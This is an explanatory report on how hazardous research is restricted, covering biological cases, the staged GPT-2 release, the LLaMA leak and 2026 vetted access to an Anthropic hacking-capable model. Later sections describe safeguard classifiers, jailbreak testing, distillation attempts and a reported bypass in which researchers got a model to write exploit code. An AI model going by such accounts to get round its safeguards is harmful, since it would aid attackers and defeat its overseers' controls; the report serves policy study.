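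Esvelt, a biologist who develops ways to spread genetic changes through wild populations, conceded that the project's benefits might have outweighed its risks. He mainly objected that other experts had no chance, before the work began, to suggest safer ways of getting the same benefits. They might have proposed testing the vaccine without publicising where the virus came from, or demonstrating the technique on a virus with no deadly relative.

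This criticism holds even if the vaccine was worth developing, which makes it stronger than the argument over whether the paper revealed anything new. The journal's committee saw the work only after the team had finished, so it could not have asked for a safer experiment.

In *Horsepox synthesis*, Lewis (2018) asked whether the synthesis of horsepox was a case of the unilateralist's curse, in which one scientist out of 100 pursues research that ought to be left alone. Even if each of 100 scientists had only a 1% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead, and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would do so would be 63%.

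Horsepox fits this description in some ways. Other laboratories had already assembled much larger genomes, as Esvelt points out, so some could probably have made a similar virus. We do not know why they had not. Evans should have taken their inaction into account if they had considered the idea and rejected it as dangerous, but not if they simply had no use for horsepox.

The project also had a commercial purpose. Deferring to colleagues' judgement does not remove the incentive to make a profit or to compete for scientific credit.

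A similar project would face more obstacles today if it needed American federal money. The 2026 policy lists recreating an eradicated or extinct organism as an outcome that can make research dangerous. But a private company could still pay a foreign university to do the work, and the university would not even have to report it unless it also received American life-science funds.

Esvelt therefore looked for a control that would apply regardless of who funded the research. He wanted every company that sells synthetic DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences, a practice that was voluntary in 2018. He estimated that for about $500 million a year, governments could pay half the cost of screened DNA, making it much cheaper than unscreened DNA.

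The American government has since taken a step towards this by putting conditions on buyers. According to Harvard Medical School's list, by 13 July 2027 researchers with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow a national screening policy. The rule does not bind private buyers, but it may still affect them, because a supplier that wants university customers must set up a screening system, which it can then use for all its orders.

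### The botulinum sequence that its discoverers withheld

In 2013 two papers reported a new type of botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism. Its discoverers believed no existing antitoxin worked against it. They asked the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* for permission to publish their findings without the toxin's genetic sequence, which researchers would normally put in a public database. The journal agreed because no treatment was available.

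Unlike the H5N1 researchers, the toxin's discoverers had themselves proposed withholding details, in this case its sequence. The decision looked responsible, but Lewis, Millett and colleagues explain in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018) how it could have increased the danger. Without the sequence, few other groups could work on a treatment, and they could not easily check whether the toxin was as unusual as the discoverers had claimed.

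When other laboratories received the discoverers' bacteria, scientists there found that the toxin was a hybrid with similarities to two known types, and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. The discoverers had withheld the toxin's sequence because they mistakenly believed that no existing antitoxin worked against it, and withholding the sequence made this mistake harder to discover.

Paul Keim, who had chaired the NSABB during the H5N1 dispute, wrote a commentary on the reassessment. He accepted that scientists should reduce the risks of dual-use research, but added that "it is unethical to impede research competitors for personal, professional, or commercial motives". Scientists who hold the only copy of a sequence can decide which of their rivals may study it. Even if they act honestly, others have reason to suspect them of protecting their lead.

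Secrecy was not necessarily wrong given what the journal knew in 2013. If the first finding had been correct, publishing the sequence might have helped someone misuse a toxin with no treatment. But the case does show that scientists who withhold details need to let independent experts examine them soon, since the danger may be smaller than the discoverers think.

### A separate custodian for sensitive data

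In October 2025 researchers led by Microsoft published a paper in *Science* on the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. They found that AI tools for designing proteins could make this screening less reliable, and they worked with suppliers to improve it before publishing. *Science* published the paper without some of the data and computer code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, holds the missing material.

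A scientist who wants the restricted material applies to IBBIS, stating their identity, institution and purpose. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the applicant is a genuine researcher with a relevant project. Successful applicants sign an agreement that limits how they may use and share the material. IBBIS divides the material into levels by hazard, so someone who needs only the less sensitive data can receive it without the rest.

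Microsoft gave IBBIS money to run the system. Under the arrangement, IBBIS can relax the restrictions if the danger falls, and another organisation is to take over the data if IBBIS can no longer look after them.

Lewis and colleagues had suggested a compromise between openness and secrecy in which people who use hazardous information would have their identities checked. The NSABB had wanted something similar for the H5N1 papers. IBBIS has to vet strangers from many countries, whereas Breit's committee shared withheld fission papers among a small group of physicists.

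The main improvement on the botulinum case is that the authors no longer decide which rivals can check their work. A sceptical scientist can apply to a separate body, through a process that already existed when the paper came out. IBBIS can also loosen an overly cautious restriction without waiting for the authors to agree.

The system still depends on people keeping their promises after they receive the data. IBBIS can refuse an application, but it cannot take back information an approved user has already read, and one leak would defeat the restriction. Admitting more users makes independent checking easier but also makes a leak more likely. Like any redaction, the arrangement can only delay replication.

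### Proving a result without revealing it

Readers can sometimes check a claim without seeing the hazardous details. In a March 2026 paper, researchers at Google reported that breaking elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much of the traffic on the internet, would take a much smaller quantum computer than earlier estimates suggested. They withheld the design behind this estimate and published a zero-knowledge proof that it existed.

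A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Anna has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and her colour-blind friend Ben doubts that they differ. Ben holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and either swaps them or leaves them as they were. He then shows them to Anna and asks whether he swapped them.

If the balls were the same colour, Anna could only guess, and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers Ben can be almost certain that the balls differ, but he still does not know which is red.

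The Google team used a more complicated version of the same idea. Their secret was a circuit, the list of operations a quantum computer would perform. They published a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that would no longer match if they changed the circuit. A computer program then tested the secret circuit on many randomly chosen problems and checked that it was as small as they claimed. Anyone can use the published proof to confirm that the program ran on the circuit with that fingerprint and that the circuit passed.

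This lets readers of the Google paper check its central claim themselves, provided that the testing program is sound and tests the right thing. In the earlier cases, readers of redacted papers had to trust the authors, the reviewers or a custodian, and the botulinum discoverers showed that honest authors can be wrong.

Biologists cannot use the method in the same way, because it works only for claims that a computer can verify completely. A proof could show that a program analysed secret laboratory data correctly, but not that the data came from a real experiment or that an antitoxin would fail in a patient.

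A zero-knowledge proof also does not hide the result itself. Publishing was meant to warn cryptographers to replace vulnerable systems sooner, and it did, but it also revealed to rivals that a better design was possible. Joliot's neutron estimate had similarly encouraged other physicists in 1939.

### Deciding before there is anything to withhold

Lewis and colleagues based three proposals on the H5N1 papers, the botulinum toxin case and a 2001 Australian paper on a mouse virus related to smallpox.

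The first proposal is that scientists try to predict, before starting a project, whether it will produce hazardous information. Lists of dangerous organisms and experiments help but miss some hazards, so scientists should also ask how much a result would add to what is already public, and how many other obstacles someone trying to misuse it would still face. If a harmful project needs several pieces of knowledge, the hardest piece to discover is usually the most dangerous to publish.

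Their second proposal is to describe how much the information would help both well-meaning people and those who want to do harm. They thought the worst plausible outcome was a new weapon of terror for the botulinum research and a catastrophe that threatened civilisation for the mouse research. They therefore favoured at least limited disclosure of the botulinum data, and thought publishing the mouse research required a much stronger case.

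Whether to publish an easy result also depends on who might misuse it. A few sophisticated governments could probably rediscover it, so publishing it would help them little and might help defenders a lot. If the danger comes from many less skilled people, publishing even an easy result can remove an obstacle that most of them would never have overcome. This weakens the defence that the horsepox work revealed nothing new to experts, because non-experts might read about it too.

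Finally, Lewis and colleagues propose releasing information in whatever way gives well-meaning users the greatest advantage over malicious ones. Scientists can check who has access and avoid drawing attention to possible misuses. Publicly voiced American concern about bioterrorism, for example, prompted al-Qaeda to start its own biological weapons programme. But keeping quiet can also leave defenders unprepared. Lewis and colleagues point out that natural strains of H5N1 were also a threat, and that secrecy might have made new ones harder to monitor.

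These proposals list what scientists should consider, but don't specify who should decide or how to compare the answers. The RAND working paper is an attempt to turn similar questions into a procedure. RAND's Meselson Center, which studies biological threats, designed the procedure for deciding whether to publish its own research.

A project leader fills in a ten-question form with the initial proposal, usually in less than half an hour. A leader who foresees no hazard can skip most of it. A sixteen-question form follows within eight weeks of the project's start, or by its midpoint if that comes sooner. The leader completes both forms again at the end, before publication, in case the research has produced an unexpected hazard.

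The longer form includes scores from 1 to 5 for the likelihood of misuse and the harm it would do. The centre's managers average the scores and look up the result in a grid that gives one of four risk levels. In one example, a project scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for harm, and the recommendation is to continue the research but publish it without the methods or sensitive data. At the highest level, managers may stop the project.

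A grid like this is least reliable for rare disasters, as the RAND paper acknowledges, even though decisions about them matter most. Events with probabilities of 1% and 0.01% can receive the same likelihood score. If both would cause the same catastrophe, the grid treats them alike, although the expected harm from the first is a hundred times greater. The paper advises managers to judge such cases separately.

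The RAND team tried the questions in a planning exercise and on some of RAND's projects, but the paper gives no evidence that the questions improved decisions. Managers can consult a board that includes outside experts, but the managers make the final decision. An organisation can therefore complete every form carefully and still release something that most others would have withheld.

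## The staged release of GPT-2's weights

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a small AI laboratory in San Francisco, announced a language model called GPT-2 and said it would not release the full model because people might misuse it. Unlike biologists who redact a paper, OpenAI published its method and withheld the full model's weights. Two graduate students put a comparable model online before OpenAI released the last and largest of its four versions in November.

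GPT-2 learned to predict the next word of a text by training on 8 million web pages. Given an opening line, it could write several more fairly coherent paragraphs in the same style, and it did this much better than earlier models. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up a model's weights. Anyone can now download far more capable models for free, so GPT-2 is interesting today mainly because its staged release was the first serious attempt to delay the spread of a language model.

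### Why OpenAI held it back

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the uses the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam. People already did all of these by hand, but OpenAI worried that a model would make them cheap enough to do on a much larger scale.

*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, reconstructs how OpenAI reached its decision. A senior employee told him about sitting in an airport around the end of 2018, using GPT-2 to write fake news about Brexit and about the singer Miley Cyrus shoplifting. The employee sent the results to colleagues, who became much more worried.

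The same person said the decision was also symbolic. OpenAI's staff expected AI to improve quickly, and they wanted researchers to get used to withholding models before doing so became really important. They also felt they had to act first. In January 2019, Google researchers had described writing long, realistic articles as an exciting use for a similar model, and OpenAI's staff assumed Google would say little about the risks.

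If OpenAI mainly wanted to prevent misuse, delaying the full release was worthwhile only if GPT-2 was dangerous and others could not easily copy it. The delay could succeed as a rehearsal even if GPT-2 was harmless.

### How staging is meant to work

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It began calling the plan a staged release in May, when it published the second model.

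| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | OpenAI's main reasons for releasing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | Much weaker than the full model |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Many others could already train something similar |
| 20 August | 774 million | 50% | No attempts at misuse found, and several useful applications |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Only slightly more convincing than the previous version, and no strong evidence of misuse |

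OpenAI at first gave the sizes of the three smaller models as 117, 345 and 762 million, and some accounts still use those figures.

At each stage the developer releases a version, studies how people use it and what effects it has, and then decides whether to release the next. In OpenAI's final report on the project, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman and colleagues (2019) explain that the intervals allow time to analyse risks and benefits as the models get larger. Shevlane sees staging as an answer to an old problem in technology policy, that people often learn what a technology does only after it has spread too far to recall. A weaker version might reveal the harm before the developer releases a stronger one.

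Releasing a small model first can show how a larger one would be misused only if the harm is visible. Good machine-written propaganda looks like any other propaganda, so a developer could easily miss it. The small model must also be good enough to attract the people who would misuse the large one. If it writes too badly to be useful to them, they might ignore it and still misuse a better version.

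Staging also fails if someone else releases an equivalent of the large model first. OpenAI acknowledged in February that some researchers had the ability to reproduce its results. It hoped that withholding the weights would limit how many did so at first and give everyone else more time to discuss the consequences.

### What the intervals produced

OpenAI shared its larger models with four outside research groups, and its own staff studied them too. Some partners received the weights under a legal agreement that allowed only non-commercial research, while others could only generate text through a secure connection.

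Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University tested whether people believed GPT-2's writing. In one group of readers, 72% judged its news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. OpenAI explained in August that a person had generated the samples and picked which ones to show readers, as a propagandist might, so the result probably overstates how credible GPT-2's articles would be without human selection.

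The Cornell team also asked people to score the credibility of text from different versions of GPT-2. Text from the 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI said that the small difference between the last two made it more inclined to release the full model.

A developer that follows this reasoning compares each version only with the previous one, so it could approve a long series of small increases without asking whether the total was acceptable. Credibility rose by 0.84 points from the May model to the November one, more than four times the increase OpenAI cited for the final step.

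A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use GPT-2. Its researchers trained the model further on texts from four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The altered models could produce propaganda for each. This showed that misuse was possible, but not that any extremist group wanted to use the model or would persuade more people with it than with its own writing.

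OpenAI built a detector that identified text from the full GPT-2 model about 95% of the time. That rate is too low for a website to remove such text automatically. If a machine wrote 100 of the 10,000 posts on a site, a detector that classified 95% of both human and machine posts correctly would catch 95 of the 100, but it would also flag 495 posts by people. More than four in five flagged posts would be human-written. OpenAI estimated that a practical detector would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time.

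Generated text also became harder to detect as the models grew, and further training on a particular kind of text made it harder still. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin studied the effect of this further training on detection, and a group at the University of Oregon looked for bias in GPT-2's output.

Solaiman and colleagues describe how OpenAI's staff looked for real misuse by monitoring anonymous forums whose users had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. The staff found people discussing whether GPT-2 could help with spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases of misuse. OpenAI conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. A government planning to use GPT-2 for propaganda, for example, would have had no reason to discuss this on a public forum.

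The research was useful, but there was little of it. One OpenAI employee told Shevlane that in April a colleague had frightened him by pointing out how far they were from having enough evidence to make good decisions. The company released the second model the following month.

### The student who changed his mind

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 and would release it unless someone changed his mind. He told Shevlane that he had assumed OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. The secrecy also made the project more attractive to him, because it was "much cooler to do something scary".

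Leahy had never built this kind of model. He spent about 200 hours on it during a university vacation and thought that most people who had studied AI as undergraduates could have done the same. He estimated that the code OpenAI had published was about 80% of what he needed. The main obstacle was computing power, but Google gave him about $43,000 worth through a programme for researchers.

Leahy emailed OpenAI when he published his announcement, and by the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark, the company's head of policy, and some of the people who had built GPT-2. Clark explained the possible misuses in more detail than OpenAI had done in public. After the call, Leahy thought the risks were greater than he had supposed, but he still intended to release the model.

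Leahy then spoke to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe. The researcher told him that releasing GPT-2 would probably do little direct harm, but that the important question was whether AI developers would feel free to take their time over more dangerous systems in future. This persuaded Leahy at once. He did not want to become the famous example of someone who had refused to cooperate, and he kept the model private.

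Leahy's decision not to release his model offered less protection than he believed, because the model turned out to be much worse than OpenAI's. It is still a rare case in which argument alone stopped a release. OpenAI had no legal power over him, and its warnings about GPT-2 itself had not persuaded him. The argument that did persuade him came from an outsider he admired, and it would have applied even if GPT-2 was harmless.

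### The students who released theirs

On 20 August OpenAI reported that nobody had yet released a model as large as the full GPT-2, although it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated its work. It concluded that coordination was difficult but possible. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students in computer science at Brown University, published their own model of that size.

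Their model performed slightly worse than the full GPT-2 on most measures but better than the version OpenAI had just released. They had used about $500,000 worth of free computing from Google, though they told Shevlane most of it was wasted. They trained ten models, and the first was the best. Gokaslan thought a patient person could train such a model for less than $10,000 in a little over a month. Shevlane puts the normal cost at $25,000 to $50,000.

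Gokaslan and Cohen presented their release as a test of OpenAI's approach. They believed that an attacker could easily copy GPT-2 and that the delay therefore mainly kept it from honest researchers. They had originally wanted to study OpenAI's own model but could not get access. They had emailed GPT-2's developers for technical advice but received no reply, and they did not consult OpenAI's policy team before publishing.

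The case closely resembles the unilateralist's curse, since most of the groups with a copy of the model kept it private, but a copy was public by 22 August. OpenAI did not release its own full model until November. Shevlane still calls the staged release a partial success, because it was four to seven months before a malicious person could download a similar model.

In September the software company Salesforce released a model with 1.6 billion parameters. It was easier than GPT-2 to steer towards a chosen style or subject, which removed one reason to think GPT-2 would be of little use to propagandists. Salesforce said it had sought a review from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and charities. Shevlane found that Salesforce had dealt only with the Partnership's own staff, who gave it a list of questions to consider and did not recommend release.

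### Who cooperated

Many companies followed OpenAI in withholding models. Hugging Face, which usually shared its work openly, trained its own version and promised not to release a larger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 did the same out of respect for colleagues, although it thought people were exaggerating the danger of fake news. Facebook and Harvard researchers withheld a model with 1.4 billion parameters.

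In May, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI partially released Grover, a model they had trained to write fake news so that they could study how to detect it. Readers found its propaganda more trustworthy than propaganda written by people. The team withheld the largest version from the public but sent it to researchers who asked by email, vetting them with little more than a web search for their names. It also published the code for training the model. In September it released everything, arguing that similar models were already available.

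Companies found it easier than universities to hold a model back. A company can review its employees' work before publication and block a release, and it has lawyers and press officers who worry about its reputation. University researchers work in hundreds of separate groups, and nobody has authority over all of them.

But some companies also had commercial reasons to help people copy GPT-2. Leahy, the Brown students, the Grover team and Salesforce all trained their models on Google's chips. Google could have hindered such projects by refusing to support them, since the students at least could hardly have afforded the computing themselves. But it wanted to show customers how well its chips handled large models. According to Gokaslan, Google's staff asked only that he and Cohen release their model quietly.

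Nvidia, Google's main rival in AI chips, trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters in August 2019. It published the code but withheld the weights, which an OpenAI employee attributed to fear of bad publicity. Publishing the code made business sense because anyone who used it needed Nvidia's chips. Gokaslan said that a high school student with this code and enough money could train such a model.

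### Was the delay useful?

Machine-learning researchers largely criticised OpenAI, while people who worked on AI policy mostly approved, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Many critics suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI had shown GPT-2 to journalists before showing it to other scientists, and it was raising money that year as it moved away from being a non-profit. Shevlane points out that OpenAI could hardly have avoided this suspicion, because saying that a model is unusually dangerous also implies that it is unusually advanced. The possible self-interest gave other researchers a reason to doubt OpenAI's judgement of the danger, though it would not have made the danger less real.

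In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Cohen raised the more practical objection that withholding GPT-2 delayed work on countermeasures more than it delayed copying, because large models were the best available tools for detecting their own output. The Grover team had some evidence for this, having turned their own model into a detector.

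OpenAI had partly answered the objection in May, when it published about 250,000 samples of text from each version, including the versions it had not released. Other researchers could use these samples to train detectors. But they could not train the full model further, as an attacker might, to see whether the detectors still worked. A detector is also not much of a defence unless websites use it and readers care about the result.

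Limiting access to GPT-2 did the most damage to the staged release itself. The Grover team and the Brown students both built their own models after failing to get what they needed from OpenAI. Sharing GPT-2 with more researchers would have increased the risk of a leak but given fewer people a reason to replicate the model.

Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staging was not very useful for a model so easy to copy, but that it might set a useful precedent. Setting a precedent was also Clark's main defence. He said AI developers would one day need examples of how to handle dangerous research, and that if there were none, someone had to create them.

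GPT-2 was a good model on which to rehearse a staged release because mistakes would do little harm. The rehearsal also gave researchers practical experience of unsolved problems, such as how to approach a rival company about work that neither side had published. But warnings about a model that then does no obvious harm may make people less willing to listen to the next warning.

The precedent had some effect. Over the following year Google, Microsoft and Facebook each held back at least part of a model, partly because of possible misuse. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the controversy had changed how journalists covered new models and made companies warier of bad publicity. But researchers never agreed on a rule for releasing models, and other groups soon began releasing large ones because OpenAI and Google would not release theirs.

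### What the GPT-3 paper gave away

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and needed more than 100 times as much computing to train as GPT-2. The company kept the weights private and let customers use the model over the internet. Students had reproduced GPT-2 over a vacation with free computing from Google, but GPT-3 needed too much computing for them to do the same. More than two years passed before people could freely download a comparable model.

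The GPT-3 paper still helped other developers, because it listed the training settings OpenAI had chosen. Before training a model, developers must choose many settings, such as how much to adjust the model's weights after each batch of text. Bad choices waste money, and finding good ones takes many trial runs. EleutherAI, a group made up largely of part-time contributors, could not afford to search for the best settings for its own 20-billion-parameter model, so it based them on GPT-3's.

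By a rough estimate, knowing the settings saves a group trying to copy GPT-3 about 8% of its computing costs, or $440,000, though the true share could be anywhere from 1% to 20%. Knowing them probably shortened EleutherAI's project by about two weeks. What OpenAI withheld seems to have mattered more to such a group. With GPT-3's training code, EleutherAI might have finished two months sooner, and the lack of a ready-made collection of text delayed it by perhaps another month.

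Meta also set out to copy GPT-3 and had many more full-time engineers. Having OpenAI's code would probably have saved it only about two weeks. Withholding code therefore slows a volunteer group much more than a large company, and it would slow the laboratories closest to OpenAI even less, since they already had their own code. These figures are informed guesses, because nobody can rerun the projects with different information.

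Each copy also made the next one easier to make. EleutherAI published the text it had collected, and Meta used part of it to train its own version of GPT-3.

The most important thing in the paper may have been its main result, that a model trained with far more data and computing could do things smaller ones could not. Shevlane reports that some researchers considered the paper more dangerous than the model because it encouraged others to build larger systems. Joliot's neutron estimate had a similar effect in 1939. OpenAI's staff had discussed this problem and delayed publication by several months.

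The secrecy also prompted other groups to share their models. Meta's researchers complained that restricted access kept scientists from studying how large models worked and correcting their faults, and they offered their own model partly as a remedy. BigScience, an international group, gave similar reasons for releasing its model BLOOM in 2022.

### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. The second smallest did better than GPT-3 on most of Meta's tests, although it was less than a tenth of the size. Meta sent the weights to researchers who applied for them and accepted a non-commercial licence.

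About a week later, someone on the message board 4chan posted a link to a copy, which spread through a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could do nothing about those on private computers.

Meta had given the complete LLaMA model to many people, any of whom could pass it on, so nobody had to replicate it. Choosing recipients carefully offers limited protection when there are many of them. If 500 people each have an independent 1 in 200 chance of leaking a model, the chance of a leak is about 92%.

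In 2019, OpenAI kept the risk of losing control of GPT-2 low by working with only four outside groups, but this led other researchers to build their own models. Meta later gave far more researchers access to its own model and lost control of it within days.

The leak also spared people the cost of training. By mid-March a programmer had made the smaller models run on an ordinary laptop, and researchers at Stanford University had turned the smallest one into a chatbot for less than $600. In June two American senators wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asking how the company had assessed the risk. In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download, including most businesses.

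### How far behind open-weight models are in 2026

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, take time to match the best closed models. That delay roughly measures how much time a developer now gains by keeping its weights private.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies, for each open-weight model, the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177.

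The result depends partly on the date, because the gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. An average over a longer period is steadier. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the lag at about four months since January, slightly more than in October 2025. In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source software, calculated a lag of 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete.

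Open-weight models are further behind in computer security, where misuse is a particular concern. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that a British government institute had measured a gap of four to seven months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October that the best open-weight model matched the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier.

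Public tests may also make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an undated comparison using 17 sets of test questions, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train models on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so private tests are probably a better guide to ability on unfamiliar problems.

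Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not yet released. If a lab tests a model privately for three months and open-weight models catch up three months after its launch, the lab had a six-month lead.

These gaps are about as long as the one that protected GPT-2, even though the leading models now cost vastly more to train. In 2019 the threat to OpenAI's plan came from students and researchers who wanted access or disagreed with the delay. Today large companies in China and the United States train models close to the best and publish the weights as part of their business. They have not agreed to wait, and no US law requires them to. Mozilla reports that officials in Washington considered a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

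## Vetted access to Claude Mythos in 2026

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It kept the weights and gave about 50 organisations hosted access. By contrast, OpenAI had released GPT-2's weights in stages, and Meta had lost control of LLaMA after sending copies to researchers.

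Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that Claude Mythos had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company expected other developers to have similar models before long, and thought some of them might take less care. It set up Project Glasswing to give the makers of important software time to repair it before then.

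### What a host can control

A company that hosts a model can choose who uses it, monitor what they do and cut off their access. Anthropic has done all three. It picked the first partners itself, and organisations that joined later had to meet its security requirements. Since June it has stored, for 30 days by default, what customers send to its most capable models, so it can look for attacks spread over many requests. On the evening of 12 June, the US government ordered it to restrict two models, and it switched them off for every customer that night.

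However, a partner that loses access still has the list of flaws the model found, and anyone who steals the list can use it without the model. Vetting can also fail, and unauthorised users reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on its first day. Monitoring helps only if the host recognises misuse, but a defender's request to find flaws can look the same as an attacker's.

Rivals can also build a similar model. They may do so by training it on the hosted model's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to distill Claude. Its announcement of Mythos may also have encouraged rivals to build similar models, as the GPT-3 paper did.

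### From 50 partners to 200

The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million worth of free use. It also gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain.

Anthropic set no date for wider release, which depended on developing safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to test them first on a less capable model, where a failure would do less damage. Anthropic itself would decide when the safeguards were good enough.

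Outsiders could check a little of this immediately. One of Anthropic's main examples was a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, the developer Simon Willison (2026) describes finding a public fix dated 25 March, in code that was about 27 years old. He also quotes open-source maintainers who had recently begun receiving many good AI-written reports of flaws. Few people had Mythos Preview at the time, so other models were probably finding many of these flaws.

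On 22 May Anthropic reported in a progress update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-stage attacks. Anthropic chose which results to include, but several came from organisations that had tested the model themselves, and the results suggest a real improvement.

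On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Anthropic declined to name the new organisations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among those that received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

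In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built the safeguards needed for a general release, which it made seven days later.

### One model under two names

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. Fable 5 had safeguards against hacking that Anthropic lifted for Mythos 5.

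The main safeguards were classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. If a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, an attempt at distillation, or almost anything in biology and chemistry, the older model Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic set the classifiers to catch some harmless requests because catching only the clearly dangerous ones would have let more borderline cases through.

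Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. The company said it had spent months improving its safeguards and had doubled the staff working on them in the month before launch. The safeguards were presumably almost ready on 2 June, although nothing in that day's announcement indicated this.

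The evidence that the safeguards worked was encouraging but incomplete. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour. But the AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first test. Anthropic thought ruling out such methods was probably impossible, and aimed to make them slow and difficult enough that the company could notice an attack before it spread.

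After nine weeks, the release let anyone use the model's general abilities, but its full hacking ability remained limited to vetted users.

### The export-control directive

Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5 became public. The department ordered it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality as they used the models, so it disabled both for everyone.

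The government relied on its legal power to control exports for national security. American export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even within the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that the department had used these controls to bar distribution of the models to foreigners, and a US official confirmed the letter to Bloomberg (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)). The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind.

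The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, one of its Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

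Anthropic called this a minor lapse. It tested less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and many found the same flaws. Every model it tried could produce the demonstration. It argued that if every company had to withdraw products over such a narrow bypass, almost all new releases would stop. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

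If Anthropic's tests were accurate, the order kept very little from attackers, who could have used other models. It was also poorly matched to the stated danger. Its terms did not cover American criminals, yet partners defending hospitals or power grids lost access to Mythos 5 along with everyone else.

But officials did not have those test results on 12 June. They had a report that someone had got past the safeguards on a model whose maker considered it dangerous without them, and a suspension was easier to reverse than an attack. The judge in the *Progressive* case used similar reasoning in 1979, but he set it out in a published opinion. Outsiders cannot use a secret letter to judge how much the models would have helped an attacker.

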